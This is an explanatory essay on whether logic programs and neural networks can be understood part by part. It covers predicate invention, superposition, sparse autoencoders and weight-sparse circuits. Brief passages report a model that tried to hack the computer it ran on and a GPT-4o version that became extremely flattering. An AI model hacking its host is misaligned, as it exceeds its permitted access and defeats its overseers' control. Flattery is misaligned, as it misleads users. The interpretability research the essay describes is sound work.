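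Yu and colleagues use Prolog to test the predicates that their language models invent, which improves the learned rules. The test checks what a predicate does, not whether its name fits. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that language models can give persuasive explanations that misrepresent the basis for a conclusion, and a predicate's name could mislead in the same way. But a reader can check the name against the predicate's definition. This takes seconds for inv1 but longer when one invented predicate is built on another.

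A mistake about one part of a program can also spread to others. In *Continual learning and refinement of causal models through dynamic predicate invention* (2026), a system learned the rules of a game about crossing a field of lava. One predicate it invented, p₂, appears in the rules for both moving and dying. The paper calls the learned model immediately interpretable and matches its predicates to human concepts, but a person who misunderstood p₂ would misunderstand both sets of rules.

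### How one clause can change the effect of another

Adding a clause can remove conclusions if the program contains "not". In most logic programs, "not" means that an attempt at proof has failed. *Best-Effort Inductive Logic Programming via Fine-grained Cost-based Hypothesis Generation* (2017) gives a typical learned rule, which appears here with two facts about a bird called Pip:

```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not(penguin(X)).
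bird(pip).
swims(pip).
```

To find out whether Pip flies, a reader first confirms that Pip is a bird and then tries to prove that Pip is a penguin. No clause allows this, so the attempt fails, the "not" condition succeeds and Pip flies. Now suppose somebody adds a clause:

```
penguin(X) :- bird(X), swims(X).
```

The program can now prove that Pip is a penguin, so it no longer concludes that Pip flies. The rule about flying is unchanged, and the new clause doesn't mention flying. If Pip is a duck, the result is wrong, but someone who reads only the rule about flying will find nothing to correct. To know when that rule applies, they also need to read every clause that could help prove that something is a penguin.

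With two layers of "not", even the direction of the change is hard to predict. In MIGO's program for noughts and crosses, a move is "safe" if it doesn't allow the other player an immediate win, and a two-move win needs a safe move to which the opponent has no safe reply. Adding another way to win immediately would make fewer of the player's moves safe, which removes some two-move wins, but it would also make fewer of the opponent's replies safe, which creates others. A reader couldn't tell from the new clause alone which effect is larger.

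Two clauses can even depend on each other:

```
on_duty(ann) :- not(on_duty(bob)).
on_duty(bob) :- not(on_duty(ann)).
```

Each clause makes sense on its own. Together they allow two consistent answers, one with Ann on duty and one with Bob, and the program gives no basis for choosing between them. The method in *Induction of Non-monotonic Logic Programs* avoids this problem by banning such loops from both the background knowledge and the learned rules.

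Recursive clauses depend on their context without any "not". Cropper and colleagues give a learned program, called f, that finds the last element of a list, where the head is the first element and the tail is everything after it. Its first clause applies when the tail is empty, and gives the head as the answer. Its second clause is recursive:

```
f(A,B) :- tail(A,C), f(C,B).
```

Given the letters of "logic", the second, recursive clause removes l, o, g and i in turn. The first clause then applies, because nothing follows c, and the answer is c. By itself, the second clause says that f holds for a list if it holds for the list's tail, which doesn't show that the program finds the last element. If the first clause were `f(A,B) :- head(A,B).`, the same second clause would belong to a program that finds every element of the list. An intuitive explanation of the second clause therefore has to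 include the first.

In Prolog, the order of the clauses can matter as much as the order of the conditions. Suppose a road leads from a to b, and we ask Popper's program whether b is reachable from a. Prolog tries the first "reachable" clause, finds the road and answers yes. Swapping the two "reachable" clauses doesn't change the program's logical meaning, but Prolog now starts with the recursive one and has to find some place from which b is reachable. For this it tries the recursive clause again, and it repeats this forever without getting to the road.

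The cut, which Prolog programmers write as an exclamation mark, creates a stronger dependence. It tells Prolog to ignore the remaining clauses once it has reached that point. A common way to find the larger of two numbers uses it:

```
max(X,Y,X) :- X >= Y, !.
max(X,Y,Y).
```

The second clause is false when read on its own, because it means that the larger of any two numbers is the second. It works only because Prolog normally reaches it after the first clause has failed. But if asked whether 3 is the larger of 5 and 3, Prolog wrongly answers yes, because the query does not match the head of the first clause and Prolog goes on to the second. Cuts appear mainly in code that people write, but a learned program can rely on such code as part of its background knowledge.

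### Programs too large to read

Early learning systems showed that accurate rules can still be useless to a reader. Around 1980, researchers used ID3, Ross Quinlan's program for learning decision trees, to classify positions in chess endgames. Experts helped choose which features of a position the trees could test. But Ai and colleagues recount that the trees were so complex that chess experts had difficulty understanding them.

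These trees show a weakness in explaining parts one at a time. An expert could say what each question meant, but a question deep in a tree applies only to positions that have already passed through many earlier questions. Nobody could say why that question appeared at that point.

As a remedy, Shapiro (1983) proposed in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* that a chess expert first break the problem into smaller questions, rather than having ID3 learn one large tree. Any question too hard to answer by a simple calculation becomes its own learning problem. The expert supplies examples, ID3 learns a small tree from them, and that tree's output answers a single question in the tree above. People who cannot describe how they make their decisions can usually still provide good examples.

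Shapiro tested this on two endgames. In the harder one, White has a pawn one step from promotion, Black has a rook, and the task is to decide whether White can win from each of the 209,718 legal positions with White to move. Players of international master standard considered this difficult. The solution has nine trees on four levels, which cover such things as threats of checkmate and double attacks by the rook. It classified every position correctly. So did 50 trees that Shapiro had ID3 learn without the breakdown, and accuracy therefore could not have shown which version people would understand.

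Unlike in predicate invention, a person chose the parts in structured induction, and the intermediate questions were ones chess players already asked. An ILP system introduces a predicate because it makes the program shorter or easier to find, but shorter programs did not generally help the students in the 2018 experiment.

Michael Bain and Stephen Muggleton's early chess-endgame system instead allowed about seven clauses per predicate. This limits the size of each definition but not the size of the program. A program with 100 predicates of seven clauses each would comply. It might be decomposable, because a person could study its definitions one by one, but it would not be simulatable as a whole, because a person could not keep all 700 clauses in mind.

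Counting clauses also ignores how long each one is. The chemistry dataset on which the language models failed contains a clause with 16 conditions and 14 variables. The clause lists bonds between atoms and requires certain atoms to be different. With patience, a reader can work out that it describes six atoms in a ring, which is easy to picture. The predicate's original name, "ring6", makes this obvious. People wrote the clause as background knowledge, so machine learning is not the only source of such clauses.

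Current ILP systems rarely produce programs large enough for this to be the main obstacle. The reachability program that Popper learned in 2025 has four clauses, and the solutions to the grandparent problem in Cerna's 2026 talk have three or four. Popper searches for the program with the fewest atoms, so it favours small programs. Cerna reports that Popper solved 22% of the training tasks in ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles that people often solve almost immediately.

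Small programs also reflect how hard large ones are to learn. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) used Popper to learn tower-building rules from demonstrations. A single program for the whole task would have been difficult, if not impossible, to find, so the researchers had Popper learn one relation at a time, such as which materials may go on which level. Each result became background knowledge for the next. This resembles Shapiro's method, in which people also chose the parts.

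A program with many clauses can be easy to read if the clauses do not interact. *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) used Popper to learn a table of facts about how relations combine, then used the table to check a language model's reasoning. An entry might record that a mother's brother is an uncle. With 20 relations, the table could have up to 400 entries, but a reader could check each one without looking at the others.

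Faster learning could lead to larger programs. Another abstract in the IJCLR collection describes ReDuce, a new ILP system by Muggleton that is in some cases more than 10,000 times as fast as its predecessor. It invents predicates and produces "deeply structured" recursive programs. If systems like this succeed on larger problems, readers will have to understand more recursion and more unfamiliar predicates at once.

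### Conditions that a network computes

Everything so far assumes that the facts at the bottom of a program are as clear as "John is the father of Mary". When the data are photographs or sensor readings, somebody or something has to turn them into facts first, and increasingly a neural network does this. Zahra Chaghazardi, in the same collection, describes a system for recognising traffic signs in which networks extract visual features and ILP reasons about them. A rule in such a system might look like this:

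```
stop_sign(X) :- red(X), octagon(X).
```

The clause is readable, but if octagon(X) holds whenever a network's output for image X is above 0.5, the network's weights define "octagon". The network might respond to the white border of the sign, or miss the shape when there is a sticker on one corner, and the rule would look the same. This may be more dangerous than an invented predicate such as inv1, which has an unhelpful name but a readable definition, because the helpful name "octagon" gives the reader no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

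Sometimes there is not even a good name. Stephen Roth and colleagues, also in the collection, give a rule learner access to embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent things. A condition can then require two things to have similar embeddings. They report better accuracy than the comparison methods on three real-world problems, but a reader who wants to know in what way the two things are similar has only the numbers.

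*World2Rules* (2026), which learns safety rules for aviation, addresses mistakes in the facts themselves. Pretrained models extract facts from the data, and the system adds a batch only if Popper can find rules that fit the combined examples perfectly. It later discards rules with too little support in the data. This should catch occasional errors, because they tend to contradict other facts. It is less likely to catch a mistake that the extracting model makes the same way every time, since the resulting facts would be consistent with one another.

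Learned probabilities cause a different problem. Gentili and colleagues reproduce a program, learned by a system called PHIL, that estimates whether a professor advises a student. Each clause has a probability:

| Probability | Clause in words |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | B advises A if both worked on project C and r holds between A, B and C |
| 0.6 | B advises A if A is a teaching assistant on a course that B teaches |
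| 0.2 | r holds between A, B and C if A and B wrote a publication together within project C |

Such programs normally treat every application of a clause as an independent chance, so calculating the share of students in the first situation who have the professor as their adviser is less direct than the apparent 30% suggests. Suppose a student and a professor wrote two publications together while working on one project, and the student also assists on one of the professor's courses.

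1. The chance that r holds is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36.
2. The first clause therefore contributes 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.108.
3. The second clause contributes 0.6.
4. The chance that at least one of them applies is 1 − 0.892 × 0.4, or about 0.64.

Every line of the stroke list also had a percentage, but only one line applied to each patient, so each percentage was the estimated risk for the patients its line covered. PHIL's numbers are used in combination, like the weights in the flu model, and learning with a different set of clauses could change all of them. The numbers also make the names less reliable. Gentili and colleagues suggest calling r "collaborated on", which fits the words of its clause well, but the program assigns only a 20% chance that two people who wrote a publication together within a project collaborated on it.

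## Can the parts of a neural network be understood one at a time?

A neural network usually has names only for its inputs and outputs, so people have to work out what everything in between means.

### Inputs, units and weights

The inputs of a language model are tokens, and they mostly pass Lipton's test because a reader knows what "growing" or "import" means. Some tokens are fragments, such as "th" or "ode", but they are still easy to recognise. The difficulty starts when the network replaces each token with a long list of numbers learned in training.

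The units of a neural network often cannot be understood one at a time. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* recounts that researchers first hoped to match each unit with one concept, such as a unit that is active whenever a text is about cats, but soon found that no such matching existed. A unit's apparent meaning can also change with the dataset. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, describe a 2021 study of the language model BERT in which the sentences that most strongly activated a particular unit shared a clear pattern, but in a different dataset the same unit responded most strongly to another kind of sentence.

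The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several of them. Suppose a network has two units and has to represent three features, "cat", "chair" and "bread". It can give each feature its own pair of outputs:

- cat: (1, 0)
- chair: (−0.5, 0.87)
- bread: (−0.5, −0.87)

On a graph, these are three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. If several features are present, their pairs add up. To measure how strongly a feature is present, a later layer multiplies each of the two outputs by the matching number in that feature's pair and adds the results. When only "chair" is present, the reading for "cat" is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the reading for "chair" is 0.25 + 0.76, or about 1.

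| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat reading | Chair reading | Bread reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Chair | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Bread | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Cat and chair | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the later layer turns negative readings into zero, it perfectly identifies any feature that occurs alone. But a person who looks only at unit 1 sees the same output, −0.5, for chairs and for bread. The arrangement works only if the features rarely occur together, because two at once give readings of half the correct strength, and all three cancel out.

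Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, call superposition a hypothesised cause of unreadable units, but the units may be more useful than their reputation suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the ordinary units of language models are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as features extracted with special tools, where sparse means that few units matter for a given behaviour. A person may therefore need to examine only a few units, but each could still have several meanings.

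A weight connects two parts of a network, so it is hard to explain if either part is unclear. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for short descriptions of when single weights matter. In two ordinary language models, they found reliable descriptions for only 1.5% and 0.4% of the weights they sampled.

### Looking for better parts with sparse autoencoders

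If a network spreads its features over many units, researchers can try to recover the features and treat those as the parts instead. Since 2023 their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the outputs of one layer of the first. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) sets out the standard form:

1. The encoder takes the layer's outputs x and calculates the strengths of the features, h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E). There are more features than units, and ReLU turns negative values into zero.
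2. The decoder tries to rebuild the layer's outputs from these strengths, as x̂ = W_D h + b_D.
3. Training adjusts both to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, which is the squared error of the rebuilt outputs plus λ times the sum of the feature strengths. The second term pushes most strengths to zero.

In the example with two units, an encoder could use the three arrows themselves. When only "chair" is present, the encoder gives strengths of 0, 1 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds (−0.5, 0.87) exactly. When "cat" and "chair" are both present, the encoder gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the decoder returns (0.25, 0.43), half of the correct (0.5, 0.87).

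Training might fix this, but by introducing a fourth feature, "cat and chair", that is not one of the three we built the network with. To rebuild the mixture exactly from "cat" and "chair", both need a strength of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A feature that points straight at (0.5, 0.87) rebuilds it with a penalty of λ. If cats and chairs often occur together, training will tend to favour this fourth feature. The parts that a sparse autoencoder finds can therefore depend on the penalty as well as on the network.

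The features come without names. To label one, a person or a language model reads the texts in which it is most active and writes down what they have in common. The usual test of a label resembles forward simulation. A language model drafts a description from some examples, then predicts which new texts will activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions. As with the animal photographs, the score depends on the mix of test cases. If a feature is active in 2 of 100 texts, a model that always predicts the feature will be inactive scores 98%.

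*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out a deeper problem, which the researchers who introduced this kind of test had already acknowledged. The test cannot distinguish a label that describes what a feature does from one that describes something that tends to occur alongside it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives an example. One feature was strongly active in passages where a model worked through a problem, such as subtracting 5 from both sides of an equation, so "reasoning" would have been a natural label. But the feature followed vocabulary that often appears in reasoning, and it was equally active in plain descriptions of objects or artwork that used words like "cube", "category" and "accurately".

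A label that correctly names a feature's topic may not reveal how the feature affects the model's behavior. Astral Codex Ten describes an Anthropic experiment on a model that sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active during these attempts. Blocking them made the model more aggressive, although their activity had suggested that blocking them might make it safer. The features had apparently helped the model reject risky actions.

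A label may also be accurate only for the kind of text used to produce it. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) notes that the standard tests use a single language, and cites a finding that writing a non-Latin language in Latin letters activates a largely different set of features. A label such as "greetings" might be accurate for one script but not another. Labels written by people have problems too. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) examined the features active at the word "growing" in a small model. One feature's short human label left out a detail that the automated label included, but the texts that activated the feature most strongly suggested that the automated label was also partly wrong.

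Two studies from 2026 cast doubt on the tests themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built autoencoders with either the features' directions or their patterns of activity fixed at random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when their features were used to detect concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 when the features were used to change a model's behaviour. Every direction, even a random one, is most active on some texts, and a good judge can often find something those texts share. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the network itself uses the feature.

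*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) ran a similar check on a network that processes images. Two scores meant to measure whether each feature has a single meaning did not clearly distinguish trained autoencoders from untrained ones, and a third score was higher for the untrained autoencoder. Some measures did distinguish them, including the paper's own, which match features to concepts. Readers therefore need to know which test supports a claim that features are interpretable.

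### How much of a network the features cover

Decomposability requires an explanation of every part, so it also matters how much the features leave out. One measure, "loss recovered", requires running the language model three times, as *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) explains. The first run is normal. In the second, the autoencoder's rebuilt outputs replace those of the layer, and in the third, zeros replace them. The score is

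(L_zero − L_rebuilt) / (L_zero − L_normal)

where L is the model's prediction error in each run. Suppose the error is 3 normally, 3.35 with the rebuilt outputs and 10 with zeros. The score is 6.65/7, or 95%, although the model has become noticeably worse at predicting text. The score looks high partly because filling a whole layer with zeros does so much damage.

Another common measure is the share of the variation in the layer's outputs that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that this can also be misleading, because much of the variation may lie along one dominant direction, which autoencoders rebuild almost perfectly. If a share w of the variation lies along that direction, the error in everything else is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported error. When w is 80%, a reported error of 5% means the autoencoder misses about 25% of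 the rest, which contains most of the content. Letting the dominant direction bypass the autoencoder reduced this content error by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models. A substantial part of the content remained unexplained in all of them.

Researchers sometimes call the remainder "dark matter". *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) hypothesises that much of it consists of ordinary features that the autoencoder has not learned, in which case larger or more specialised autoencoders could find them. If some of it does not consist of such features, learning more of them will not explain that part.

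A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, avoids the list of features. One model describes a layer's outputs in English, and another tries to rebuild the outputs from the description. The description is easier to read than thousands of labelled features, but it covers the state of a whole layer on one text, so a reader still doesn't learn what any particular unit or weight does.

### Training a network to have readable parts

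Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make a network's parts readable through training, rather than search for readable parts in a finished network. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in each table of weights to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A unit with so few connections cannot easily share a feature with many others, and this pushes training toward keeping features apart.

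They then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. They gave a switch to every node, meaning every unit and every number passed between layers. A node that is off always outputs its average value over the training text. A second round of training kept the weights fixed and adjusted the switches, with a penalty for each node left on. They wanted the smallest circuit with an error of at most 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

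Among models that predicted code about equally well, the circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary dense models, in which almost no weights are zero. The circuits were also necessary for the tasks, since switching off only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance.

One circuit selects a single or a double quotation mark to close quoted text. The text opens with a bracket and a quotation mark, which together form one token.

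1. In the first layer, one unit is positive for both kinds of opening token, so it detects a quotation. Another unit is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. In a later layer, an attention head decides which earlier tokens to draw on. It relies on the detector, so it picks out the opening token.
3. The head copies the type from that token to the current position. A positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single mark more likely.

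The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and every part has an explanation as plain as those in the XOR network. Unlike the XOR network, this circuit came from gradient descent. However, its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections play no part in this task. When Gao and colleagues checked the nodes on the full range of training text, only some had exactly one meaning.

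Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Suppose the cut-off is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, above the cut-off, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05. The circuit should therefore fail on long lists, and Gao and colleagues confirmed that the complete network does. Dense models of similar ability failed too. A label is sometimes not enough to understand a node. "List depth" is a good name for the node that carries the average, but the size of its output matters as well as whether it is active.

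These examples make the method look somewhat better than it is. Gao and colleagues worked through the circuits for only three tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The readable networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the computation needed for training a "terrible cost". For a given total number of weights, a sparser network has smaller circuits but predicts code less well. Larger networks improve this trade-off, but the researchers have had difficulty keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

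Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse networks will ever match the efficiency of dense ones, so they also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal values. When they changed the quotation type represented in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark after a double one. A similar test with a different task had a weaker effect. These early results suggest that a readable model could help people find parts of an unreadable one.

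A more serious doubt is whether the method for finding circuits finds ones the model actually uses. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with models trained on simple stories, and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. One task was to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. Drori then replaced this with a nonsense task, where the correct word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. By switching nodes off, Drori found a circuit that got this right more than 95% of the time. It had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the sensible task. The model had no reason to have learned the nonsense rule, so the search must have built the circuit from nodes that do other things.

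Some nodes also changed their meaning. One was active for male names in the complete model but for female names in the circuit. In another task, the model had to continue sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", to match the first name. The search used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many circuits did this, and failed when both names had the same gender. In those cases, the complete model gave the right answer an average probability of 81%, so it cannot have relied on that rule.

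Drori concludes that the search for circuits is flawed, not that sparse training is. Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using zero gave smaller circuits, but Drori thinks the averages might have given more faithful ones. The problem still affects any study that judges circuits only by their size and accuracy, because a small, accurate and readable circuit may describe something the network doesn't do.

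### When does a single weight matter?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided this problem by not choosing a task. To find the texts on which a single weight makes a difference, they set it to zero, ran the network on a large amount of text, and recorded where its predictions changed. For each weight, a language model then read the passages with the largest changes and wrote up to 100 short computer functions, each a guess at what those passages have in common. One function returns true when the current token is "import" or "from".

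A function f describes the weight if it passes two checks. Let E be the network's normal prediction error, and let D be the increase in error when the weight is zero everywhere.

- Recovery: restore the weight only where f is true. If the error is now E₁, recovery is 1 − (E₁ − E)/D. A high value means that f covers the places where the weight matters.
- Inverse: restore the weight only where f is false, and calculate the same quantity. A low value means that the weight does little anywhere else.

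Suppose the normal error is 2.000 and rises to 2.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight where f is true lowers the error to 2.001, recovery is 90%. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the error only to 2.009, the inverse is 10%. A weight passes if recovery is at least 75%, the inverse is at most 25%, and f is true for at most half the tokens. The function about "import" and "from" had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

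The researchers tested Gao and colleagues' sparse model, Drori's sparse and dense models of the same design, and the dense model Pythia-70m. They left out weights that were zero.

| Model | Pass on the text used to write the function | Pass on new text | Pass reliably across ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
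| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last column is the most informative because some functions pass on one text by luck. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, where sparse training raised the share of readable weights from 1.5% to 9.6%. The order of the four models is more certain than the exact percentages. The order stayed the same in every variation, but the percentages changed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the functions. The paper's abstract also gives a range of 12 to 31%, which matches none of the columns.

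The true share of readable weights could be higher. The functions depend on only a few neighbouring tokens and can't express conditions such as "inside an open quotation", so a weight with a clear role might fail. Weights with larger effects were easier to describe, and in the sparse models about a quarter of them passed reliably.

The method can also show more detail than a label for a whole unit. One unit in Gao and colleagues' model is active mainly on numbers, so "detects digits" would be a reasonable label. The descriptions of its nine nonzero input weights include separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

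All of these descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it computes, as the researchers acknowledge. Someone can know that a weight matters at the word "import" without knowing what it contributes there. Even 15% is far too low for decomposability. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that zero weights are trivially easy to explain, so most parameters are readable. By that count, a network with 99% zeros is at least 99% explained, even if nobody has examined its other weights. But the zeros do nothing, and removing them would leave the same calculation with the same unexplained weights.

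### Splitting the weights of an existing network

Training a sparse network from scratch takes a lot of compute, and most people want to understand models that already exist. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from a dense network and replace a table of weights W with the product of two tables, A and B, both mostly zeros. This adds a row of units between A and B, each of which takes in a few of the original inputs, as listed in A, and passes the result to a few outputs, as listed in B.

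For example, a new unit might add the first input to twice the second, then send 3 times the result to the first output and −1 times the result to the second. This unit contributes 3, 6, −1 and −2 to four of the original weights. Adding up the contributions of all the units gives an approximation of W.

The method matched the accuracy of earlier methods in replacing a single weight table while using less than 1% as much text, and the resulting circuits needed fewer connections. This held for GPT-2 and for larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-27B. Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 of the main weight tables in GPT-2 Small at once. After further training of the nonzero values, the prediction error was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a sparse network trained from scratch with about the same number of nonzero weights. Their method used 21 million tokens, while training from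 scratch used 2.9 billion, but their method also benefited from the training GPT-2 had already received.

The new units have fewer connections, but they aren't necessarily meaningful. Yan and colleagues examined six units in a circuit for comparing numbers. Four seemed related to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to grammar or names. They based these descriptions on the 20 passages in which each unit was most active, and didn't test whether the descriptions could predict its activity on new text. They also found that some units affect one another's contributions, and caution against assuming that every unit is independent or has a single meaning.

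### The case against looking for readable parts

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that it is a mistake to try to understand large networks part by part. In their view, these networks are complex systems, whose important behaviour emerges from vast numbers of weak interactions. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare such systems to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following molecules. Like Lipton, they point out that people are not transparent either. They prefer representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many units and can detect and change properties such as honesty without explaining the units.

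They also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave out unusual cases, which is where many of the risks are. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while such an explanation might fill a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, the model would probably not need to be so large.

This is a strong argument against making a large network simulatable, but a weaker one against decomposability. Like a very large additive model, a network could be too big to understand as a whole and still have a clear explanation for each part. The point about unusual cases also applies to decomposability, because a part's label can leave out exceptions. Astral Codex Ten mentions a feature that researchers had labelled "God" but that was active on vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on text with no apparent connection.

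Hendrycks and Hiscott's other main argument rests on the field's record. Some early methods for highlighting the important parts of an image gave almost the same pictures after researchers scrambled layers of the network. A 2023 study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla took months to find the units involved in one task, and those units did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In 2025, Google DeepMind reduced its work on sparse autoencoders after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* later described the team's wider shift from reverse-engineering networks towards methods that help with specific problems.

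Potts (2025) responds to such doubts in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study without despair. Researchers can measure and change every number in a network, which no biologist can do with a brain, but this access does not guarantee that the parts have meanings people can grasp. Potts also lists cases where analysis led to better models, starting with an image classifier in 2013, but concedes that he has no success story for safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely flattering, for example, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, no analysis of its internals helped to fix it.

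Leo Gao defends the aim of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. A well-known circuit from 2022 contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, and its description did not cover the ordinary layers. The sparse networks handle behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units. Gao acknowledges that this compares networks trained to be readable with one that was not. Gao's two larger concessions are that every existing method scores zero under the strictest tests researchers have devised, and that randomly chosen units and connections are much harder to read than the ones in the published circuits. The second matters most for decomposability, which concerns all of the parts. It also makes Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's random sample of weights better evidence on this question than any single circuit.

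One commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding is possible even with unlimited time. To be certain about one part, a person would have to rule out any hidden structure elsewhere that changes its effect. Networks can also compensate when researchers remove a part, which makes its normal role hard to measure. In the logic program, a new rule about penguins also changed the effect of the clause about Pip the bird, but a reader can search for every clause that mentions penguins. The influences on a unit in a dense network come from almost everywhere.

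### Does a discovered part belong to the model?

Lipton's definition of decomposability applies to the parts of the model itself. The weights and units of a sparse transformer are clearly parts, whether or not anyone can explain them. It is less clear whether the features of a sparse autoencoder qualify, because the autoencoder is a separate network that isn't used when the model runs.

In the example with cats, chairs and bread, a later layer multiplied the outputs of the two units by −0.5 and 0.87 to measure "chair". The network itself does this calculation, so "chair" is a part of the network even though no single unit stands for it. If no later layer combined the outputs in roughly this way, a researcher could still calculate the same number and give it a good label, but the network would not use it. Whether a discovered feature is part of the model therefore depends on how the rest of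 the model uses it, and a label test can't show this because it measures only when the feature is active.

Accurate reconstruction does not settle the question either. As a check on their method, Yan and colleagues split a table of weights in two other ways, one of them based on random numbers. Both reproduced the table exactly using entirely different units, much as 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6. Researchers therefore need some further reason to call one set of units the network's own. They may prefer a set with few connections because it is easier to read, but that does not prove the network works that way.

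A description of a network's parts can match its behaviour without showing how it works. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a tool that replaces a network's layers with sparse features and traces the connections between them. In a toy network whose workings were known, the tool could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same answers. Similarly, a list of every grandparent in a family would match the grandparent program on that family but leave out the step through the parent.

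Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more optimistic. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations, which people can extract and understand, and that how well an explanation fits a network is well defined. If they are right, a discovered part can be correct or incorrect like any other scientific finding, though that would not make today's methods reliable.

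Finding such parts takes software, so they don't count under Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' definition of decomposability. They can count under Lipton's if the model's own calculations use them. But Lipton also requires an explanation of everything else, including whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild and the weights that no description fits. A large language model with some well-understood features therefore has, at most, what Murdoch and colleagues call modularity.

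## Does understanding the parts let a person predict the output, or the reverse?

A person who understands a model's parts often can't predict its output, even though the parts and the connections between them determine that output. It is also often possible to predict the output without understanding the parts.

### From parts to output

Explanations of parts are rarely exact, and small errors add up over a long calculation. Suppose a reader follows 50 steps and predicts each result correctly 98% of the time. If errors at different steps are independent and a single error spoils the answer, the reader will get the final answer right with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. For a 95% chance, the reader would have to be right about 99.9% of the time at every step.

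Suppose a reader misjudges each of 50 steps in 2% of cases. The accuracy of the final prediction depends on how those errors overlap. If one misunderstanding causes all of them, they fall on the same 2% of cases, and the reader is right 98% of the time. If no two errors fall on the same case, the reader gets every case wrong, since 50 × 2% is 100%. In a network, some errors may also make no difference to the output. A unit that fires when its total reaches 1 gives the same output for 1.4 as for 1.6. The accuracy of each step therefore does not determine the accuracy of the final prediction.

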